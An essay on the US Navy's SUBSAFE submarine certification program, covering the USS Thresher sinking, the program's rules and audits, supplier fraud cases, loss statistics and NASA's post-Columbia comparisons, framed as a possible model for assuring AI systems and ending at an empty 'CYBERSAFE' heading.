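# The US Navy's SUBSAFE program as a model for assuring AI systems

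## The loss of USS Thresher and the certification rules that followed

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's Submarine Safety Program, is the set of rules the Navy uses to certify that a submarine will stay watertight and that its crew can surface it if it floods. The Navy created the program in June 1963, two months after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Designers, suppliers, shipyards and crews follow the rules from a submarine's first drawings until the end of its service. Many of the rules correspond to particular lapses that investigators found in 1963. NASA has studied the program as a model for human spaceflight. It may also be a model for advanced AI, where developers and regulators need a way to decide whether a complicated system is safe enough to use.

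### The sinking

Thresher was the first of a new class of attack submarines, fast, quiet and built to dive much deeper than earlier boats. On 9 April 1963 it left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine after nine months of repairs and alterations. The next morning, about 200 miles off the New England coast, it began a dive to test depth, the maximum depth it was permitted to reach. The rescue ship Skylark kept in touch by underwater telephone. According to the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), the dive began at 7:47. At about 9:13 Thresher reported "minor difficulties" and said it was trying to blow, that is, to force seawater out of its ballast tanks with compressed air. Two garbled messages followed. At 9:18 the Navy's listening arrays picked up a noise like that of an imploding hull.

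In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's interpretation of those minutes. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure, each made by melting a silver alloy into the gap between a pipe and its fitting. One or more of them probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Its only remaining way to surface was to force compressed air into the ballast tanks. But the air was damp, and it cooled as it expanded past several narrow points in the pipes. The moisture froze and blocked the pipes, and too little air got through to offset the weight of the incoming water.

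The ice is the best-supported part of this account because the Navy reproduced it. During the inquiry, engineers tried a long ballast blow on Thresher's sister ship Tinosa at the pier. Ice formed on small strainers in the air line and choked the flow, according to a 2021 analysis of the testimony, published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The strainers had been added to keep dirt off the valve seats. Before the sinking, crews had tested these systems for only a few seconds at shallow depth.

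### Which failure came first

The exact cause remains unknown. The court of inquiry wrote that flooding "in all probability" began the disaster, but warned in its next opinion against treating conjecture as fact. Its computer runs suggested a broken pipe between two and five inches across. The court listed a bad brazed joint as one of several possible sources, along with a failed hose, a cracked casting and hidden damage from explosive shock tests the year before. The U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) said that no further evidence had emerged to settle the matter.

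Bruce Rule, who analyzed the acoustic recordings for the Navy in 1963, rejects the flooding theory. In his letter, NavSource's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, he argues that the sinking began with an electrical failure. On his reading, the power supply to the reactor's coolant pumps became unstable at 9:09 and failed at 9:11. The pumps stopped, the reactor shut down, ice blocked the ballast blow, and the submarine sank intact until its hull collapsed at 2,400 feet. His main evidence is that neither Skylark nor the listening arrays heard anything like the overwhelming noise a jet of water makes at test-depth pressure, which the court itself observed when it staged one in a dry dock. A crew facing such a jet would also be unlikely to speak of minor difficulties.

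That is a serious objection, but Rule's timeline also has a problem. It puts the first attempt to blow the tanks at 9:09.8, more than a minute before the power failed. A captain who still had propulsion would need a reason to blow the tanks then. In the court's preferred reconstruction, the reason is flooding that began at about 9:09. Rule infers that propulsion was already unavailable by then, which the unstable power supply might explain but does not prove.

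The Navy began releasing the inquiry papers in 2020, under a court ruling won by James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, and a group of volunteer researchers. The papers have shifted attention from the first failure to the lack of any way to recover from it. Bryant's U.S. Naval Institute analysis describes coolant pumps running at high speed, which required power from the steam-driven generators. At low speed, the pumps could have run on the battery, and the reactor might have stayed on. After a shutdown, the standard procedure cut off steam to the engines, although Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the nuclear propulsion program, testified that leftover heat in the reactor could have driven the submarine to the surface. The crew had needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in a drill days before the trip, but had less than ten minutes on the day of the sinking.

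Bryant's group takes a middle position on the flooding. In a second U.S. Naval Institute article, published in 2023, the group judges a major flood unlikely but thinks ordinary leakage, perhaps through brazed joints, may have made the submarine too heavy to recover once it lost power. The article also reports that the acoustic chart Rule based his testimony on is missing from the released files, so nobody outside the Navy can check his reading against the original. The Independent quoted a Navy spokesperson standing by the 1963 conclusions, and Bryant said in WHRO's *After its own submarine tragedy, the U.S. Navy adopted a safety program* that the cause is still heavily debated.

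The dispute matters for judging SUBSAFE. If a joint failed first, the program addresses the whole accident, from the leak to the failed blow. If Rule is right, the initial fault was electrical and lay outside what SUBSAFE certifies. The program would then have helped only by giving the crew a ballast system that worked.

### 145 joints out of 3,000

The shipyard had a chance to find bad joints before the dive, and how it used that chance explains much of what the Navy did next. Brazed joints had already failed seriously on six submarines, including Thresher. On USS Barbel, a five-inch joint gave way at about 650 feet in November 1960, and investigators found poor quality control in the brazing at Portsmouth, which was then building Thresher. Pressure tests were unreliable, since joints that had passed them later failed. By early 1962, however, shipyards had an ultrasonic test that could measure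 how much of a joint had bonded.

In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships, the headquarters responsible for design and repair, told Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasonic team on Thresher throughout its stay and to examine as many joints as possible. The yard had put the inspection on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis, meaning the team could test joints only as far as it could without delaying the ship. The team began with uninsulated joints that were easy to reach. By 29 November it had tested 145 old joints and rejected 20 (13.8 percent).

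Sullivan applied that rate to the whole ship. Twenty out of 145 is about 13.8 percent, or about 414 of 3,000 joints, which is why he said more than 400 could have been substandard. With a sample of 145, that estimate is imprecise. If the team had picked the joints at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate would run from about 9 to 20 percent (using Wilson's formula for proportions), or roughly 270 to 610 joints.

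But the team did not pick at random, and no formula corrects for that. Joints that an inspector can reach easily may also have been easier to braze well, in which case the hidden ones were worse. Or the difference may have been slight. Evidence from USS Skipjack, which Portsmouth tested in the same year, shows how far the answer can depend on the choice of joints. Captain John Guerry, a shipyard officer, gave the U.S. Navy court these figures:

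| Joints tested by ultrasound | Tested | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresher: accessible, uninsulated | 145 | 20 | 14% |
| Skipjack: already rejected by eye or pressure test | 59 | 29 | 49% |
| Skipjack: between hull valve and backup valve | 116 | 24 | 21% |
| Skipjack: chosen "on a random basis" | 109 | 18 | 17% |

The last row is the closest to a fair sample in the record. It comes from a different ship, but 17 percent of 3,000 joints would be about 500, well within the range above. The Navy's "more than 400" is therefore a reasonable rough figure, though its precision is partly due to luck.

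A substandard joint could still hold. The standard called for at least 40 percent bond overall, and in an earlier check of Thresher's hydraulic systems the Bureau had knowingly left six substandard joints in place. All six survived the shock tests. Thresher had also made some 40 dives to test depth. Several senior officers argued that this kind of history showed a joint was sound. The argument had some merit but was weak after Barbel.

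On 4 December the shipyard decided not to strip the insulation and test further. It told Thresher's commanding officer, but not the Bureau or anyone above him in the operational chain of command. Less than three weeks earlier, the commanding officer had written that flooding at or near test depth was the most dangerous condition in his ship. After the decision, Thresher stayed in the yard for another four months because of other work. The court called the decision poor judgment and the rejection rate a clear sign that more needed to be done.

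### The rules of 1963 and 1974

The court also found that Portsmouth was in some cases treating building specifications as "goals rather than requirements", and that no organization in the Navy had submarine safety as its sole responsibility. It recommended that shipyards follow specifications or get the Bureau's approval for every exception, that the Bureau audit the yards more, and that yards test, certify and document the brazed joints in hazardous systems on new submarines. It also wanted welded joints instead of the larger brazed ones.

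The Bureau of Ships issued the Submarine Safety Certification Criterion on 20 December 1963. It set design requirements and processes for certifying a submarine and keeping its certification valid. The Navy amended it 37 times over the next 11 years and in 1974 turned the result into a manual, which remains the basis of the program.

SUBSAFE's stated aim is "maximum reasonable assurance" of watertight integrity and the ability to recover from flooding. This is neither a guarantee nor a calculated probability of survival. The Navy works mainly from fixed requirements built up over generations of submarines. In a joint study with the Navy, NASA (2002) saw little sign of probabilistic risk assessment at Electric Boat, one of the Navy's two submarine builders.

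SUBSAFE's scope is deliberately narrow. Other Navy programs handle fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not cover whether a submarine can carry out its mission. Sullivan summarized the scope in a 2019 lecture: "Flooding and flooding recovery; that's it" (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*). This restriction has a drawback, as the argument over Thresher's electrical supply shows, but it lets everyone working on a submarine know exactly which parts fall under the strictest rules.

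Those parts make up the certification boundary, which includes the pressure hull and its supporting structure, every system that contains seawater or is exposed to it, and whatever the crew needs to recover from flooding, such as the high-pressure air for the ballast tanks. Each class of submarine has boundary books with diagrams of the boundary, so that a pipefitter or a purchasing clerk can look up whether a given valve is inside it. The Navy has redrawn the boundary as recovery equipment improved. According to NASA, when computers took over steering and diving on the Virginia class, a Navy team wrote ten rules for the critical functions, under an overarching rule that software must not be able to take control of the submarine from the crew.

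The Navy certifies design, material, fabrication and testing inside the boundary. For a pipe joint, this means the approved drawing calls for a suitable joint, the metal is the one specified, the worker made the joint by the required process, and the finished joint passed its tests. Success in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. A joint made of the wrong alloy, for example, may pass its pressure test and corrode later.

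### Why good work without records does not count

Proof in each area is objective quality evidence, which NASA defines as statements of fact about quality based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. In practice, this means weld forms, test sheets, assembly records and similar documents, signed by the person who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence the Navy has no basis for certifying the work, however skilled the worker or good the result.

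The gaps in Portsmouth's records show why this was necessary. Its workers had tested about twice as many joints on Skipjack as on Thresher, but they kept no record of which joint was which, so nobody could later determine whether a particular joint was sound. The pressure-test records for Thresher's seawater systems were so poor that the court of inquiry struggled to establish which joints the yard had tested. Brazers and inspectors also routinely fixed bad joints on the spot without reporting them. Even if every repair was excellent, management could not tell how often the brazing process went wrong.

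Keeping records can slow the work. In the same testimony, Guerry was asked why his people had tested so many fewer joints on Thresher. He said that the job there required them to identify each joint, and that they had let the paperwork bog them down. SUBSAFE makes the record part of the job, so a joint is unfinished until its paperwork is done, however long that takes.

### One valve, from purchase to repair

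The procedures that Sullivan and NASA describe can be followed through a single part, say a replacement seawater valve.

Control of the valve begins with the purchase contract, which must impose the SUBSAFE material requirements on the supplier. When the valve arrives, the shipyard inspects it. At Portsmouth, this can include chemical analysis of the metal at three levels of rigor. The yard then marks the valve and keeps it in controlled storage so that nobody confuses it with an ordinary valve of the same shape. Before installation, a worker can check the marking against a Navy database to confirm one last time that the material is certified.

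A mechanic installing a valve covered by SUBSAFE follows written instructions and the standards they list, then signs to certify that the work complied. Whoever tests the valve records the results. If something departs from a requirement, such as a dimension slightly out of tolerance, the mechanic cannot approve it. The yard must seek a waiver or deviation from the engineers who hold technical authority, who are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Someone who did not do the work then reviews the whole file, and the yard keeps it for the life of the submarine. The file becomes a small part of the package the Navy uses, after an audit, to decide whether the submarine can go on sea trials. A second review follows the trials, before the Navy clears the submarine for unrestricted operations.

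Suppose the valve starts to leak eight years later. The valve lies inside the boundary, so opening it to replace the seal disturbs work the Navy has certified, and the repair falls under re-entry control. Someone must authorize and plan the job before it starts, and the paperwork must identify the work and the standards it has to meet. The people who authorize, perform and certify the repair and its tests all sign by name. An independent reviewer checks that the file is complete and the test documents are accurate. At Portsmouth, the quality assurance office signs last. The yard can close the re-entry and treat the valve as certified again only when every certification is in order.

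Re-entry control fills two gaps in the way Portsmouth handled work on Thresher. In March 1963, after the final test of the seawater system in the after part of the ship, someone over-pressurized a nearby tank. Its top moved by an inch or two and displaced the pipes mounted on it. Workers repaired and tested the tank, but the yard decided that the pipes had suffered no undue stress and did not test them, and it never retested the seawater system. Calculations after the sinking suggested that the yard was right about the stress, but it had made no calculations at the time, and the system went to sea in a condition that nobody had tested. The court also noted that Portsmouth had no standard way to keep a central record of which components workers had removed or disabled.

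### Keeping the clearance

Re-entry control covers the work people do on a submarine. Corrosion, wear and repeated trips to depth also change it, so the Navy schedules inspections through the Unrestricted Operation/Maintenance Requirement Card program. Each card covers a test or inspection of the hull or of equipment needed for recovery. It specifies when, where and how to do the check, how much to examine, what result is acceptable and how to report it. The crew does some checks and a maintenance base does others, while the most demanding require a shipyard.

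The Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE today, tracks the due dates and results across the fleet. Under the card system, a submarine that misses a required inspection can lose permission to submerge unless the command approves a waiver. This reverses the arrangement at Portsmouth, where the schedule determined how much inspection Thresher's joints received.

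## Audits, independent authority and the safety record

Signed records are useful only if the people and organizations that produce them do the work properly, so the Navy has also run audits since 1963. In a certification audit, auditors examine one submarine at the end of its construction or a major shipyard period. They check a planned sample of its objective quality evidence and inspect a sample of the installed equipment. In a functional audit, they visit an organization, such as a shipyard, contractor or engineering office, to see whether its procedures can produce work fit to certify. They read its policies and watch people at work. According to Sullivan, the Naval Sea Systems Command's headquarters also gets these audits, and shipyards, field offices and the fleet must audit themselves.

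The Navy needs both certification audits of individual submarines and functional audits of the organizations that build them, because a submarine can pass while its yard is getting worse, and it is hard to predict problems in the next ship from one ship's records. Functional audits also take time. NASA observers spent 23 to 27 September 2002 in Groton, Connecticut, watching the Navy audit Electric Boat and the Navy office that supervises it.

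### Who can stop a certification

An auditor who finds a problem may not have the power to make anyone fix it. The Navy addresses this by dividing authority among three headquarters offices. The technical authority consists of engineers, each holding a formal warrant for a subject, who set the requirements and decide whether to grant waivers. The program manager runs the construction or overhaul and must ensure the work meets the requirements, but cannot waive a test to save time. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance.

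All three offices take part in the final sign-off. The program manager works through a formal checklist, and the other two offices review and approve the documents. The manager then presents the package to a certifying official, with representatives of both offices present, and attests that the submarine's material condition is satisfactory. Any participant can stop the process until someone resolves the issue they raised. The official must confirm that everyone agrees, and discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions, before approving the submarine for sea trials.

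The arrangement is less independent than it may sound. The Program Executive Officer for Submarines, whose organization buys the Navy's submarines, certifies new ones. The Deputy Commander for Undersea Warfare certifies them after a major overhaul. When Sullivan testified in 2003, that officer's directorate also contained the safety office and the engineers who represented the technical authority at the sign-off. The certifying official therefore has reasons to want the submarine delivered, and much depends on whether the others who must agree are willing to use their veto. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies major accidents, told WHRO that managers in charge of deadlines and costs cannot overrule the Navy's safety staff. Figures on how often anyone had stopped a certification would have been better evidence, but Sullivan did not give Congress any.

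The offices also need enough experienced people to judge the work. In 1998, facing cuts and an aging workforce, the command began a hiring effort that brought in more than 1,000 engineers, but departures reduced the net gain to 300. Sullivan told Congress he was still worried about the command's ability to support and oversee submarine construction and maintenance.

### The lapse of the 1980s

The Navy did not create the safety office until September 1985, and did so because the program was slipping. In 1984 the command had ordered an evaluation of all of SUBSAFE to see whether people were still following it with the necessary discipline. When the new office began its audits, it found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and there were also several incidents and breakdowns involving SUBSAFE components. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior submarine specialists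 to review the program at the places that did the work. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

According to Sullivan's summary, past success had led to an unacceptable level of complacency, and people had begun to treat standards as goals. The reviewers also found a lax attitude toward keeping each submarine's configuration consistent with its approved drawings. The court of inquiry had criticized Portsmouth in almost the same words in 1963. The attitude had returned in just over 20 years, even though SUBSAFE was designed to prevent it.

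Audits and component failures indicated problems with SUBSAFE during those years, but the Navy lost no submarine to flooding. Anyone judging the program by its losses alone would have concluded in 1984 that it was working perfectly.

In the 2019 lecture that McKnight reported, Sullivan described this as a cycle in which disaster leads to reforms and reforms lead to success. After a couple of generations of turnover, the leaders have never experienced the disaster, and they grow complacent. He also urged the Navy to investigate near misses fully, because several things usually go wrong together and fixing only the most obvious one leaves the others in place.

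The Navy tries to break the cycle with mandatory annual training about Thresher. Employees watch a video about the submarine and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. The submarine force also studies Challenger. Leveson told WHRO that SUBSAFE's success makes such reminders necessary, since it is hard to keep believing an accident could happen when none has happened in your whole career. The reasoning is plausible, but Sullivan offered no measurements showing whether the training changes how people work. The evidence that the Navy corrected itself in the 1980s comes from the review and the audits.

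### Three decades of false steel tests

Even a disciplined auditor can miss a false record. For about 30 years, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied the Navy's submarine builders with steel castings that had failed their tests. Bradken Inc., which acquired the foundry in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified the test results. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) counted more than 240 affected productions of steel, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy. The affected castings went to 30 submarines.

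Many of the falsified results were for toughness tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit, according to the Associated Press' *U.S.: Company provided subpar steel for Navy submarine hulls* (2020). Thomas told an investigator that she may have changed them because she thought it "a stupid requirement" to test at that temperature. No ocean is that cold, but the Navy wanted steel that would hold in a collision. Steel becomes more brittle under a sudden blow as well as in the cold, so a cold test leaves some margin for impact. As a metallurgist at a supplier, Thomas had no authority to drop the requirement, whatever its merits.

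The fraud was discovered in May 2017, when the metallurgist being prepared to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not due to fraud. The company later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation and its efforts to reduce the risk, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020).

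Bradken paid $10,896,924 under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, half of it as restitution. The agreement covered at least 50 batches of steel and only the period from August 2009 to May 2017. Prosecutors also charged the company with major fraud, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it carried out reforms. Thomas pleaded guilty in November 2021. In February 2022 a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and fined her $50,000.

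The Justice Department blamed Bradken's internal controls and did not discuss the Navy's audits, which had missed the falsified results for so long. The closest thing to an official explanation comes from the Department of Energy, another customer of the nuclear supply chain. Its *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022) warned that routine inspections would probably not have caught the bad results, because of the kind of test involved. In a Charpy test, a swinging hammer breaks a small notched bar of the steel, and the energy absorbed shows how tough the metal is. The test destroys the bar, so nobody can repeat it on a finished casting without cutting out more metal, and an inspector normally relies on the test card.

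Checking more cards would not have helped, because a false card looks the same as a genuine one. If half the castings had false results, a random sample of ten files would already contain at least one of them 99.9 percent of the time. Investigators established the extent of the fraud by comparing the foundry's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. In principle, an auditor with access to those records could have made the same comparison years earlier. The foundry also lacked the separation of authority that the Navy requires at headquarters, since the person in charge of the laboratory also certified its results. Bradken's reforms added positions to oversee testing and introduced a laboratory information system with controls against fraud.

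The Navy checked the affected submarines and the castings waiting to go into new ones. By February 2022 it had spent nearly $14 million on the problem, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, and it was still monitoring some of the substandard parts. Representative Joe Courtney, then chairman of the House subcommittee that oversees shipbuilding, said in The Day's *Submarine supplier mishaps lead to call for hearing* that the suspect castings had tested within the acceptable range. Prosecutors did not allege that any part had failed. The Navy added audits and inspections at Bradken but kept buying from the foundry. Courtney described the company as "pretty much" the Navy's only supplier of such castings, which limited the Navy's leverage.

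It is uncertain how far this counts as a failure of SUBSAFE itself. In *Navy Has 'Mitigated' Risk of Suspect Steel From Company in Federal Fraud*, USNI News could not establish whether any of the castings were SUBSAFE components. Prosecutors said that builders used Bradken's castings to fabricate hulls. The pressure hull is inside the SUBSAFE boundary, but a submarine also has outer structure that is not. At the least, the Navy depended for decades on false test records from a supplier of steel for its submarine hulls.

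### Faulty welds at Newport News

In September 2024 the Navy learned that welders at Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, one of the two yards that build its submarines, had not followed required procedures. *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024), a Military.com article, listed three ships already in service: the aircraft carrier George Washington and the submarines Hyman G. Rickover and New Jersey. The other 23 were under construction or in maintenance. Air Force Times (2024) reported that the shipyard's owner, HII, acknowledged that some welders had "knowingly circumvented certain welding procedures" but ruled out malicious intent. Janes reported that an initial assessment found that fewer than two dozen welders were involved.

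The Naval Sea Systems Command, acting as technical authority, determined that the welds were not on components that affect safety or operations and that the three ships in service were safe. This suggests the submarine welds were outside the SUBSAFE boundary, where a certification audit would not have covered them. New Jersey had joined the fleet on 14 September, ten days before the Navy Secretary learned of the problem.

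As at Bradken, employees exposed the problem. Some of the Newport News workers reported themselves, and others called the company's hotline. The yard and the Navy then referred the matter to the Justice Department. Auditors who work from records depend heavily on such reports, because a welder who skips a step can still sign a form saying it was done.

An earlier problem with pipe welds, when Northrop Grumman owned the yard, led the Navy to tie up the first three Virginia-class submarines. The findings of that investigation were more reassuring. According to Fein in *Navy Report*, it found that improper welds were unlikely to fail during a ship's life, and that any that did would leak before breaking, giving the crew time to respond.

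### Sixteen losses before, one since

Sullivan's main evidence for SUBSAFE is a count of losses. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, in May 1968, with 99 men aboard. At the old rate, it would have lost about 21 between 1963 and 2026.

Sullivan gave the total without naming the submarines. The published histories of individual boats yield a list that also comes to 16, though the Navy's own list may differ slightly:

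| Main cause | Submarines |
|---|---|
| Flooding, or sinking below a safe depth | F-4 (1915), G-2 (1919), S-5 (1920), Squalus (1939), O-9 (1941), R-12 (1943), Thresher (1963) |
| Collision or grounding | F-1 (1917), H-1 (1920), O-5 (1923), S-51 (1925), S-4 (1927), S-26 (1942), Stickleback (1958) |
| Battery explosion and fire | Cochino (1949) |
| Unknown | S-28 (1944) |

SUBSAFE targets the kind of accident in the first row, so it could have prevented about seven of the 16, or eight if S-28 flooded. Even that estimate is high, since G-2 was already out of service when it sank at its mooring, and S-5 flooded because the crew left the main air intake open during a dive. The program does nothing to prevent collisions, although it may help a submarine survive one.

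The early losses also involved very different submarines. Both S-5 and Squalus took in water through the large intake that supplied air to their diesel engines, and a nuclear submarine's main engines need no air. The older boats spent most of their time on the surface, where ships could run into them. Starting the comparison in 1945 is fairer, but that leaves only three losses before SUBSAFE, and only Thresher was lost to flooding.

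A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the average danger per year had never changed, each loss would be equally likely to fall in any year, and we could calculate how often chance alone would put so many of them before SUBSAFE. A single loss in the 81 years since 1945 would have an 18/81, or 22 percent, chance of falling in the first 18. The other figures below are calculated the same way, using the Navy's assumption that Scorpion's loss was not caused by a flooding failure that SUBSAFE would have addressed.

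| Losses counted | Before SUBSAFE | Since | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, from 1915 | 16 in 48 years | 1 in 63 years | Less than 0.01% |
| Flooding, from 1915 | 7 in 48 years | 0 in 63 years | 0.3% |
| All causes, from 1945 | 3 in 18 years | 1 in 63 years | 4% |
| Flooding, from 1945 | 1 in 18 years | 0 in 63 years | 22% |

Submarines clearly became safer over the century. The last row is the closest test of SUBSAFE, but it is inconclusive. It is also biased in the program's favor, because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to a loss, so the earlier period had to include at least one. Without Thresher, the Navy had no flooding losses between 1945 and 1963 either. If the true rate since then had been one loss every 21 years, the Navy would have had about a 5 percent chance of going 63 years without one.

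Yearly loss counts don't separate SUBSAFE's effect from the effects of changes in fleet size, crews and training. The Navy had more than 200 submarines at the end of the Second World War and has had about 70 in recent decades, so a year without a loss now represents fewer voyages. Bryant, the retired submarine captain, told WHRO that Thresher's manuals were out of date and that its crew had not had enough time to train. Better manuals and longer training would have reduced losses even if the Navy had never started keeping weld records.

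The loss of Scorpion does not settle whether SUBSAFE works. Sullivan said that the submarine was not SUBSAFE certified and that the evidence pointed to a cause the program would not have addressed, but the cause remains in dispute. If he is right, the loss has no bearing on whether the program works. If a flooding failure sank Scorpion, the loss would be evidence in the program's favor, because the submarine had not been certified. The case does show how slowly certification spread, since the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea five years after the loss of Thresher.

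USS San Francisco provides more direct evidence, because a collision severely tested the protections that SUBSAFE covers. On 8 January 2005 the submarine hit an undersea mountain southeast of Guam at high speed. One sailor died and many others were hurt. The impact tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the pressure hull held, and the crew surfaced and brought the submarine back to Guam. A navigation failure caused the collision, but watertight integrity and the ability to surface saved the ship. A strong original design deserves part of the credit, and nobody can say whether an uncertified submarine of the same class would have sunk.

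In May 2012, a worker set a fire aboard USS Miami during an overhaul at Portsmouth, the yard that had built Thresher. The Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much. Fire is outside SUBSAFE's scope, but the program's record is unbroken only if Miami is not counted as a loss.

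## The Columbia report and the attempts to copy SUBSAFE

NASA started studying SUBSAFE about six months before it lost the space shuttle Columbia. In August 2002 NASA and the Navy began a benchmarking exchange, each to examine how the other kept its crews safe. In January 2003 Navy visitors watched a flight readiness review at Kennedy Space Center and saw Columbia up close. On 1 February Columbia broke up while returning from orbit, and all seven astronauts died.

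### What NASA learned from the exchange

NASA had issued the exchange's first report on 20 December 2002. Its team was impressed that the Navy set clear, achievable requirements, rarely waived them and had a separate organization check compliance. At NASA, program managers could negotiate the requirements for their own projects. For critical systems, the Navy told contractors how to do the work, while NASA had moved toward contracts that specified only the result.

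The Navy's audits were also more detailed than NASA's. In a vertical audit, inspectors choose a few critical components and check the installer's training records, the test results and the origin of the metal for each one. NASA did something similar after an anomaly, but not routinely before a launch.

Six weeks before NASA lost Columbia, the team suggested that NASA consider an independent safety compliance organization with its own funding. The team doubted that a central technical authority like the Navy's would be practical, and said its suggestions did not imply that NASA's existing processes were inadequate.

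The report also listed differences that limit the comparison. Each class of submarine builds on earlier ones, so the Navy can base its requirements on long experience. NASA had far fewer hours of shuttle operation to learn from. Extra margin is also harder to carry in a spacecraft because it adds weight and volume.

Another difference was the chance of recovering from a failure. A flooding submarine may still be able to surface, while a shuttle with a damaged heat shield has to come back through the atmosphere. But the exchange's second report, by NASA (2003), grouped submarines with the shuttle as systems in which a failure can quickly become catastrophic. Naval reactors were the exception, because designers had given them large safety margins and long response times.

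The December report also contrasted the Navy's fixed requirements with NASA's probabilistic approach, which estimates how likely a part is to fail. In practice, the two agencies' methods were closer than this contrast suggests. Electric Boat rated hazards on a grid of likelihood and consequence much like NASA's, and used simulations to estimate reliability. The official accident investigation, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), found that NASA had no program-wide database of risks to support its estimates.

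NASA and the Navy meant different things by a requirement. The July 2003 report described NASA's requirements as goals, some of which NASA knew it could not meet. Managers documented each shortfall in a waiver. The Navy set the minimum it needed for safety and expected everyone to meet it. It accepted some departures on submarines already in service, but could limit a submarine's depth or speed until the yard fixed the problem.

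### What the Columbia board praised

During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the wing. The board that investigated the accident blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. Over 22 years, managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. When engineers asked for pictures of the damage, managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. SUBSAFE instead requires proof that a submarine is safe.

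In chapter 7 of its report, the board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force launches. It praised SUBSAFE mainly for its rules and checks, such as keeping program managers from changing requirements on their own. The board also considered SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure, which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's worry that same year about having enough experienced engineers. It did not discuss the lapse of the 1980s. The board drew on the exchange's first report and a presentation by a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, so its praise is not an independent test of SUBSAFE.

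The board admired Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion organization, more for its handling of people and communication. The director serves for at least eight years, and the staff record the reason for every technical requirement. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers must examine it critically themselves. Naval Reactors had also taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 people since 1996.

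The board concluded that SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors both kept technical authority separate from program management. This describes SUBSAFE well, but it is doubtful for Naval Reactors. According to NASA, the director of Naval Reactors was responsible for both the program and its safety, and the organization was more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Naval Reactors had never had a reactor accident, so separating the two kinds of authority cannot be the only way to run a safe program.

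### Who could waive a shuttle requirement

The board's criticism of NASA rests on firmer evidence, because investigators examined the shuttle program directly. The program controlled its own schedule, budget, requirements and waivers. It also paid for most of the safety staff who were supposed to check it. One safety official at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the program, the center and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

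NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77 percent). More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA issued a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, so the total makes it look more careless than it was. Still, with thousands of waivers on file, it was hard to spot the few that mattered most.

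The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and that alone could waive them. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because the shuttle's problem database included only the foam strikes that NASA had formally declared anomalies, which hid how common the strikes were.

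As the exchange team had pointed out in July, each person with an independent veto reduces the project manager's authority, and with it the manager's accountability for the result. Someone higher up then has to take responsibility for safety.

### What NASA set up

NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in late 2003 to run tests and analyses independently of its programs. By early 2005 it had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, supported by engineers with warrants for particular subjects, as in the Navy. That summer an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, accepted that NASA had met the board's demand for a detailed plan. But seven of the panel's 26 members criticized NASA's leadership of the wider return-to-flight effort.

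Michael Griffin, who became NASA administrator in April 2005, replaced the warrant system within about two years. The new technical authorities for engineering, safety and health worked through the management of NASA's field centers. They were still separate from the programs, but the administrator could overrule them.

Griffin did so in June 2006, when he decided to launch the shuttle Discovery even though the chief engineer and the head of safety had both recommended against it because of the risk from foam. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. In the Navy's certification process, either objection would have blocked approval until someone resolved it.

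The shuttle's later record does not show whether the reforms worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, then completed all 22 flights after Columbia safely. At the old loss rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 percent. NASA also changed the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights would not isolate the effect of technical authority.

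### CYBERSAFE

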